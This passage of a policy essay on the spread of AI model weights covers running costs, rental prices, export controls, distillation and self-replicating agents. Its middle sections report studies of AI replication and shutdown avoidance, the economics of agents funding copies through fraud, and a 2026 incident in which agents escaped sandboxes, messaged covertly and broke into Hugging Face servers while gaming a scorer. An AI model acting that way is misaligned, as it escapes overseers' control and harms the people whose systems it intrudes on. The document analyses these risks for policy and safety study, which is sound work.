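Anyone who expects hardware to keep large models scarce should take that history seriously. But the films stayed the same size, and people in 2010 could download those that had been too large in 2002 because their connections had improved. Home memory for running models is growing much more slowly than connection speeds did. Nvidia's best gaming card went from 24 gigabytes to 32 in one generation. A trillion-weight model, compressed as in Epoch AI's calculation, would need 540 gigabytes for its weights alone, about 17 times as much as the newer card has. If memory grew by a third with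 each generation, home users would have to wait about ten more generations.

Two graphics cards are too few to forecast how much memory home users will have, and a manufacturer could decide to sell them much more. For now, though, home users gain abilities mostly because developers make small models more capable. Home users can run a small model with abilities similar to those of last year's frontier model, but not the frontier model itself.

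An older model is enough if the user only needs a certain level of ability. A model that can write convincing fraudulent emails does not become worse at it when a better one appears. An older model is less useful to someone competing with people who have the latest one, such as an attacker looking for flaws that defenders have already looked for. Watching a film involves no such competition, which is one reason pirates lost so little by waiting a few years.

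### Falling prices and rising rents

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared the cost of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI reported that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least about threefold a year.

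The two results can both be right, because Epoch AI reported a minimum and found large differences between tasks. But they lead to very different forecasts. If the cost of 10,000 equally capable agents fell by a factor of three each year, $126 million would become $14 million after two years. At a factor of five it would become about $5 million, and at a factor of ten about $1.3 million.

Someone with a stolen file would not get all of that saving. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to economic forces as well as to better hardware and more efficient methods. When competition makes a provider cut its prices, people running their own copies save nothing. Much of the improvement in efficiency also comes from new models that do the same work with fewer weights. Someone who wants to use a particular file benefits only from better chips and better software for running it.

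Meanwhile, the chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. The rental price of an H200 rose 160% between January and late October, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported another weekly rise in the H200's rental price.

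One likely reason is that demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens used was growing about tenfold. It called the comparison highly uncertain because nobody knows how large the models processing those tokens are. If the estimate is roughly right, large models could stay expensive to run even while a given level of ability gets cheaper.

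People can still rent a machine to run a large model instead of buying one. An afternoon on eight H200s costs a few hundred dollars, which many hobbyists and most criminals could afford. Finding a machine to rent may be harder. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of chips to "trying to buy drugs". Jarvislabs says that customers who choose a chip listed as available often get only a place on a waiting list. The shortage mainly hurts people who need many machines for months. Someone who needs one machine for an afternoon can try again the next day, though they still need an owner who will rent to them.

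### Wider access, and the lead that remains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why capabilities can spread widely without everyone becoming equal. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone can reach a higher level with the same money (the "performance effect"). Big spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead.

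Their example of the access effect is a program that recognises objects in pictures. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A toy version of their model makes the other effect easier to see. Suppose that performance *p* depends on investment *i*, in dollars, and efficiency *e* like this:

p = log₁₀(e × i)

Suppose also that a dangerous ability appears when *p* reaches 10.

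| Investment | e = 1 | e = 10 | e = 1,000 | e = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, $1 billion | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Smaller company, $10 million | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Individual, $10,000 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The large developer is always five points ahead of the individual, so it reaches the dangerous ability first. The individual eventually reaches it too, but by then the developer is at 15.

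In this model, people can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes its weights lets everyone else skip the investment. The individual in the table would then jump to the developer's level, if they could run the developer's AI model. This is probably one reason Epoch AI found a lag of months on gaming cards. If efficiency only tripled each year, the individual would take more than ten years to catch up without published weights.

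The lead can also disappear when a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, more spending barely improved accuracy, so smaller developers caught up. An ability may also have a practical ceiling. Once a model can write a fraudulent email that nobody can tell from a real one, a better model does not help the fraudster much.

Even if models reach a performance ceiling, whoever has more chips can run more copies, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use this advantage for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models do. They acknowledge that this would not work everywhere. In biology, designing something harmful may be easier than finding a cure, and a thousand copies of a model working on defence may not make up for one used to attack.

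### When is one copy enough?

Many harmful uses need very little hardware. Someone making fake sexual images of a real person needs one small image model and a good home computer. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs a few minutes with a model that can produce them. If the model is large, they can rent a machine for an hour, and the cost will hardly deter them.

Some uses that sound enormous need only one machine. A million fraudulent emails, each tailored to its recipient and 500 tokens long, come to 500 million tokens. One eight-chip machine could generate them in under a week for about $6,700. Sending the emails without getting caught would probably be harder than producing them.

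Breaking into computers falls somewhere in between. An attacker who wants to get into one company may need only one flaw, and a machine running for a few days might find it. Searching all widely used software for flaws would take far more computation, and so would fixing them. Defenders have to cover everything an attacker might try, so they need more computation than attackers do. They are also more likely to have it, if the companies that own the chips are willing to help.

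Running thousands of copies matters most for continuous work, such as operating a popular chatbot or replacing a large staff. Epoch AI estimated that Google was producing about 130 million tokens of output a second across its products. Matching that output with a trillion-weight model would take about 144,000 H200 machines, which would cost $55 billion a year at Nebius's price. Someone who stole the weights of a leading model could not offer the public a rival service on any ordinary budget.

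A rival AI company or a powerful government could make much fuller use of stolen weights. It may already own tens of thousands of suitable chips, and it could rent enough for 10,000 agents for $126 million a year, about a quarter of Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for training Grok 4. The high cost of running a model gives such a thief a reason to steal one, because the money it saves on training can go towards running the copy.

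## What changes if a copied model can act without a human operator?

So far, a person has always operated the copied model by downloading the file, renting a machine and deciding what the model should do. The last of the six inferences, that use grows only as far as people want and operate copies, depends on that person. It could fail if a running model can get hardware, pay for it and start more copies of itself.

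### Taking the person away

Pirated songs and PGP spread because people wanted them, and the law worked best on people and companies with something to lose. A copied model that can act without a human operator might not depend on such people.

Human demand is the first limit on the number of running copies to disappear. The number of copies of a film playing at any moment can't be much larger than the number of people who want to see it. But if copies of a model can start other copies, one person launching the first may be enough to produce many more, even if nobody wants them.

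Most of the models on Hugging Face do nothing because hardly anyone runs them. Running one means finding a machine, starting the program, restarting it after a crash and paying the bill. A model that could do all this itself would not sit idle for lack of human interest, so neglect would also stop being a protection.

Without a human operator, courts also lose their usual target. Lawsuits frightened file sharers because a court could take their savings, but a copy of a model has no savings of its own and can't be imprisoned. Its training may have made it unlikely to break the law, but anyone with the weights can train that away, as they can other safeguards. Courts can still reach the companies that rent out machines or handle payments, and whoever launched the first copy, if the police can identify them.

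The need for hardware remains. Every copy occupies a machine that belongs to someone, and running it uses electricity that someone pays for.

### Earning the rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, worked out what an AI agent would need in order to keep itself going. It must first earn at least as much as it spends:

E[R] ≥ C

To keep running without a human operator, a copied model needs its expected revenue over some period, E[R], to cover C, the cost of running the model, renting servers, using other paid services, making payments and repeating failed work. However much money it has, the company hosting it can still switch it off. To survive that, it needs copies on other hosts, and new copies have to start faster than hosts shut the old ones down.

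If the copies live on what they earn, those earnings also have to pay for new copies, so one can join the two conditions. Suppose that each copy earns *R* a week and costs *C* to run, that setting up another costs *K*, and that hosts shut down a share *λ* of the copies each week. The number of copies then grows only if

(R − C) / K > λ

In a made-up example, if a copy earns $300 a week, costs $250 a week to run and needs $500 to set up another, it can pay for a new one every ten weeks. The number of copies would fall if hosts shut down more than a tenth of them each week. To maintain their number, copies must earn enough to replace those shut down as well as cover their own running costs.

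Cheap copying keeps *K* low. Sending a one-terabyte file costs about $112. If every new copy needed its own training run, *K* would be at least millions of dollars, and no agent could multiply this way.

There is little evidence so far that agents can earn enough to pay for their own computing. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the Nebius price used earlier, that would rent an eight-chip machine for less than five hours. Thirty such agents sharing the machine would together earn $6,000 a week, but renting it would cost about $7,300. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the work. Newer models may well do better. Qu and colleagues still regard self-supporting agents as a near-term possibility, partly because running costs are falling quickly.

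However, competition could keep the copy's earnings low. If anyone can download a model and have it write blog posts, the price of blog posts should fall towards what the cheapest operator pays to run the model. Large companies that own their chips pay a fraction of the retail rental price, so a copy that rents chips at retail would probably lose money doing the same work. Fraud is a more promising source of income for the copy, because law-abiding competitors stay out of it.

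METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, considered exactly this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It asked whether AI agents outside anyone's control could grow into a large population, and found no decisive barrier:

- **Income:** METR pointed to scams in which criminals pose as a company's manager or supplier by email. It calculated that 5% of that business would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
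- **Hardware:** It thought that agents could get past basic identity checks by using shell companies, or could buy ordinary gaming cards.
- **Shutdown:** It expected agents to spread over many small, hidden sites. After talking to experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of them.

The analysis considered what future agents might manage, and nobody had observed such a population. The 5% share is also an illustration. Someone would also have to plug in the gaming cards, so the agents would have to hire people or trick them into helping. Hidden sites built from such cards would suit small models much better than a trillion-weight one.

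An agent can avoid renting a large machine by paying for hosted access to a model. According to Qu and colleagues, some services accept cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account. Unlike weights that spread and run on their own, copies of such an agent contain only the program that calls the model, so the company hosting the model can cut them all off at once.

Legal enforcement may also remain more effective than the scenario suggests. Qu and colleagues expect that the first people to launch such agents will want a share of the profits, either through a wallet shared by all the copies or through a kind of tax on each copy's earnings. People who collect money have something to lose, and investigators may be able to trace the payments to them. There would be no such payments to trace only if the person who launched an agent gave up any claim on it.

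### What the tests measured

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities and tests each one: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running out of human control. In one task, a model has to sign up for a cloud account. In another, it has to get a copy running on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

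AISI tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. A model can meet this standard even if it fails most of the time. By the same formula as for leaks among many recipients, a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

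The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but all failed an identity check that required a fake document and a matching selfie. Some runs are hard to interpret because the model reported finishing a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

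Scores have risen quickly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

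As a rough calculation, if each of four stages succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed 13% of the time. If the model could try the sequence ten times without consequences for failing, the chance of at least one success would be 75%. The model's overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt has consequences for it, such as alerting the company whose machine it is using.

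Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University make a much stronger claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

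The agents had to work out how their own software fitted together, and some runs took more than 30 steps. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model server by mistake. But the weights were already in a folder the agent could read, and the researchers had supplied a machine with eight data-centre chips, enough to run two copies. The agent did not have to obtain weights, earn money, find a host or hide. The experiment mainly tested one of the four abilities in RepliBench, installing a copy, and did so under easy conditions.

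The same caution applies to the paper's report of agents that avoided shutdown. The researchers added code that detected a shutdown signal and prompted the agent to replicate before it was stopped. The agent did so, which shows that a person could build a system that resists being switched off this way, but is not evidence that the model would try to escape unprompted.

The Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), describes its test as the first to cover the whole task, where earlier evaluations had tested separate parts. This is an advantage because a model might manage every part and still fail to put them together. But the researchers provided the machine that the program was copied to, so the test did not cover the whole task, which also includes paying rent for a machine and dealing with takedowns.

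*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) added one of the missing pieces. Replication in this study meant breaking into another computer and then transferring the weights, instructions and supporting software to it. An agent that takes over a machine pays no rent, so *C* in the inequality above falls sharply, but *λ* probably rises because the owner will want the machine back. A machine that can run a large model is expensive and usually busy, so its owner has good reason to notice unauthorized use.

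That study measured whether models could replicate, but left open whether they would try without being told to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models doing so spontaneously. One way to look for such evidence is to give an agent another job in which extra copies would be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes such a test, in which an agent must keep a service running while an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of it. Even in that test, a new copy would be ambiguous evidence, because a good engineer would also start more copies of an overloaded service.

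Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI systems. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it gave conflicting evidence and had serious limitations. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a low probability. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

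They add that researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities responsibly. Nobody should release an agent onto the internet to find out whether anyone can stop it. An agent could therefore succeed in a closed environment and still fail to last in the world, and the tests can't show how much its performance would differ between the two.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

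Inside an AI company, an agent doesn't need to earn money, because the company already pays for the hardware. In early 2026 METR studied whether agents could start "rogue deployments" there, meaning copies running without the company's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a company actively trying to shut them down. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR as expecting the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

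A model could do this without anyone asking it to escape or to want anything for itself. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to solve hard problems by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is often useful.

A few months later, agents at OpenAI did something similar on a large scale. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

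According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found a way to use Artifactory as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and, in under 13 hours, went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

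OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed". METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but kept pursuing the goal. Others refused to take part, so the behaviour varied even between agents running the same model.

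METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact confidential material, and because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. But OpenAI's own report gives the same main facts, even though they reflect badly on the company.

The incident is good evidence that a model can do serious things nobody wanted, including taking control of other people's computers. It is weaker evidence about self-replication, because OpenAI had launched the tens of thousands of agents itself and paid for everything they used. The agents ran commands, stored files and relayed traffic on the machines they broke into, but the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware.

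There is also no public evidence that weights left OpenAI's control. OpenAI reported the theft of login credentials, private data and source code, but not of weights. This does not prove that the weights stayed secure, because on 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud systems. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had responded by deactivating and encrypting the research model that had led the attack.

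OpenAI could stop the agents because it controlled the machines, but it was slow to do so. A team had seen signs of the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an agent evaluation that was misusing Artifactory, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, but six days later it found and shut down one more version.

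OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this kind of test. The company made this measurement itself, after the event. These protections are not part of the model's weights, so someone who copied the weights would get the model without them.

### Does autonomy remove the limit, or move it?

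Human demand may no longer limit the number of copies, since a single launch could lead to many more. Hardware and money may still limit it, because a copy can't run without paying for a machine or stealing access to one.

For now, the second view fits the evidence better. None of these studies found a model that supported itself, obtained its own machines and kept running while people tried to stop it. An agent has to do all three at once, and the best results so far come from doing one or two of them in a laboratory.

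But the new limit is less dependable than the old one, because better computers might raise an agent's profit, whereas they don't increase the number of people who want to see a film. In the earlier example, a copy earned $300 a week and cost $250 to run, so it could pay for a new copy every ten weeks. If running costs fell to a third and earnings stayed the same, it could do so every two weeks or so, and hosts would have to shut down about 43% of the copies each week to keep the number from growing. Competition would probably push earnings down too, so this is the worst case, but even a smaller rise in profit would speed up copying.

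Companies run huge numbers of agents because customers and researchers want them, and this demand also funds much of the hardware. An unauthorised copy could use machines that someone has already paid for, so the need for money would hardly restrict it, even though the company still has to work within a budget.

The inference about demand weakens well before any model can support itself. It assumes that a person chose to operate each copy in use, but one person can already start thousands of agents without following what each of them does. A criminal who wanted to run many copies would once have needed many helpers, but with capable agents he mainly needs machines and the money to rent them.

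Copies that act without an operator are much harder to shut down if the model's weights are public. OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping models on its own computers. If copies of an open-weight model behaved the same way on rented machines, the developer could not switch them off, and each host would have to find and stop the copies on its own machines.

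## What can still limit the spread of models once the file is free to copy?

A host that shuts down a rented machine stops one copy of a model, but others can act earlier. Developers decide how well to guard their weights and whether to publish them, websites decide which files to offer, and chip owners decide whom to serve. Easy copying mainly undermines attempts to stop two willing people from sharing a file. It affects the other controls less, though several of them have their own weaknesses.

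### Guarding unreleased weights

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sorted defences into five security levels, according to the attackers that each should usually stop. It described the attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
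| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agency, routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading spy agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Stealing a frontier model for $10 million would cost about 2% of what Epoch AI estimated for training Grok 4, so a government that wants such a model has a good reason to try stealing one. RAND thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level of security in its report, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. Much of its advice was simpler, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them.

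The size of the file also helps the defender. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose a company allows 10 megabits per second out of such a system. A one-terabyte file would then take

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds

or just over nine days, which gives the company time to notice. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of ordinary text a second, so the limit need not inconvenience customers much. A thief could compress the weights first or carry out a disk. But copying is quick and cheap only for someone who controls the connection, and before a leak that is the owner.

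Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 measures would stop the most capable state hackers. Outsiders can't easily check what any company has achieved since.

The companies also have to plan for a new kind of attacker, their own AI agents. The attackers RAND described were teams of people, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the leading laboratories should show they can contain their own agents before they ask governments to restrict anyone else's open models. He is right that their security needs work, but a break-in at OpenAI doesn't make it safer for another company to publish a dangerous model.

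### Testing a model before publishing it

Nobody can withdraw a popular model once people have copied it, so a developer has to find its dangers before publishing it. How safely the model behaves when hosted is a poor guide to how safe it will be after release, because users who have the weights can train its safeguards away.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst that users could do with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. They then trained it to do well at dangerous biology tasks, using a web browser, and at hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden string.

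The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It did better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but only slightly. OpenAI decided that the release would add little risk.

This is much better evidence than testing the model with its safeguards on. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions, but the company made the final decision itself. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, which lets risk build up from one release to the next. It also reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

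Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the file. In 2024 NTIA's *Public Safety* said that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might work, but that researchers knew little about how well it would. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To filter the text, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms and used a small classifier to select which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

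The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

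The largest of these attacks took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the six-operations rule. One H100 chip could do that in roughly nine hours, for less than $20 at $2 an hour. So the experiment does not show what a government laboratory could do with a large budget, though finding that much dangerous text would be harder than paying for the chip. An easier way round the filter is to include the missing information in the question. A filtered model could use the information when the researchers did this, so a good search tool may supply what the filter removed.

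Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. A chemistry tutor or a customer-service program doesn't need instructions for making a virus more dangerous, but a model that repairs software needs to know what a security flaw looks like.

*Deep Ignorance* weakens the claim that whoever has the file has the capability, because a developer can partly choose which capabilities the file contains. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing each model before release, with independent oversight, and giving the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers. That would handle domestic misuse better than an export control does, but it would not bind a developer in a country without such a requirement.

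### The US rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export control specifically for model weights. The control covers only "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, 2025), meaning models with unpublished weights and both civilian and military uses.

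The rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Assuming six operations per parameter per training token, South Korea's A.X K2 used about a sixtieth of that. BIS believed no existing model had reached the threshold but expected some would soon. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in a group of close allies. BIS would normally have refused licences for everyone else. It also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained with chips subject to US export law.

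Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If *P* is the number of operations used to train that published model, the control began at whichever was larger:

10²⁶ or *P*

If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence. This made some sense, since a spy would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But it also let any company in the world loosen an American control by publishing a model trained with enough operations.

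Under the exemption, an American company that wanted to send its weights to one data centre in India might have had to apply for a licence, but it could have posted the same weights on the internet for everyone without one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that export law does not cover published technology, the same principle that let PGP's supporters export its code as a book. Just Security also points to a political reason for the exemption, the backlash a few months earlier against a California bill that would have covered open models.

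Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until a new rule removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since nobody had to obey it, the rule is not evidence of whether controlling closed weights works. The directive against Anthropic in June 2026 was based on a different order and cut off hosted access.

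### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 debate

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Much of the argument in Washington took place between those dates. American officials knew the file was coming and had no legal power to stop a company in Beijing from posting it.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using Nvidia servers in Thailand that export controls should have kept from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the allegations.

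Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell hosted access, pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that a group of 179 startups wrote that losing these models would be "a tax on intelligence". The administration put the bans aside for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Nearly everyone involved stood to gain or lose money, so which side each company took is weak evidence about how dangerous the models were.

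The government's legal powers were also narrower than the threats suggested. Stout explains that putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could sell to it, but would not stop anyone in the United States from downloading its model. The law that presidents use for most economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing. One example is an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

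The government could instead put pressure on companies that run the model for others. In 2025 officials considered letting American firms host Chinese models only if the firms guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*. This could work rather well for a model as large as K3. At one byte per weight, it takes at least 20 H200 chips just to store K3's 2.8 trillion weights. In practice that means three eight-chip machines, at about $130 an hour, so most people who want to use K3 need a host. Moonshot relies on this need too, since its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

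Liability for ordinary users would have a more uneven effect. A bank would probably stop using a model as soon as its lawyers saw a risk. A fraudster already faces prison for fraud and would hardly be deterred by another offence, and a hobbyist running a small model on a gaming graphics card is hard to detect. The record industry had a similar experience with file sharers.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews are pointless unless governments also ban the models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. He is probably right about small models, but those companies include most of the hosts of very large models, so a ban would still limit their spread, at least until customers moved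 to hosts abroad.

China's government is the best placed to limit Chinese open-weight models. In October 2026 its ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten. K3 has more than two trillion weights. The controls would not cover hosted access. The draft was not final, but a rule like this could stop a Chinese company from publishing its next large model, which no American sanction can do directly. It would not affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

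### Distillation needs no stolen file

Kratsios's first accusation, if true, describes a way round everything that protects a weights file, because distillation needs only the model's answers.

In 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 667 exchanges, which a busy programmer could match, so counting requests per account would not have exposed the operation. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company has an interest in the accusation.

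If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the collection would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used to train A.X K2. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training run, but a small amount of well-chosen material can change an already trained model.

Improving a downloaded model can take little data and computing. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, together with reasoning and answers from one of Google's hosted models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. When the researchers also made the model reason for longer, it solved 17 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 8 for the original model and about 13 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

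The Qwen model improved from 49% to about 60% on difficult science questions, still well short of o1-preview's 73%. This suggests that a few examples can train a model to use information it has already learned, but can't supply information it lacks. The Qwen model was also expensive to train, so nobody could have repeated the experiment for $14 without a good open-weight model to start from.

The claim about K3 is harder to assess. With the interruption in June, the public had access to Fable for at most about three weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it would have had to do most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion weights beforehand, unless it had unreported access to Fable. Both companies may have contributed to what K3 can do, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

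Stout thinks the company selling access is best placed to stop distillation, because it sees the payments, the connections and the pattern of questions. It can also show customers less. For example, OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since 2024, partly to keep competitors from using it. But a provider cannot withhold the answers, because customers are paying for them.

Even if a model's file is perfectly guarded, its answers can reveal some of the information that makes the file worth guarding, so someone who wants one dangerous answer may not need to build a model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several kinds of weapon and military equipment, without trying to get round their safeguards. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model produced,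 in at least one category, information that an expert thought export law probably controlled. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was correct.

### Chips and rented computers

The other accusation against Moonshot was about hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting chips to China.

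In November 2026, BIS issued a rule against this kind of remote access (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for American companies.

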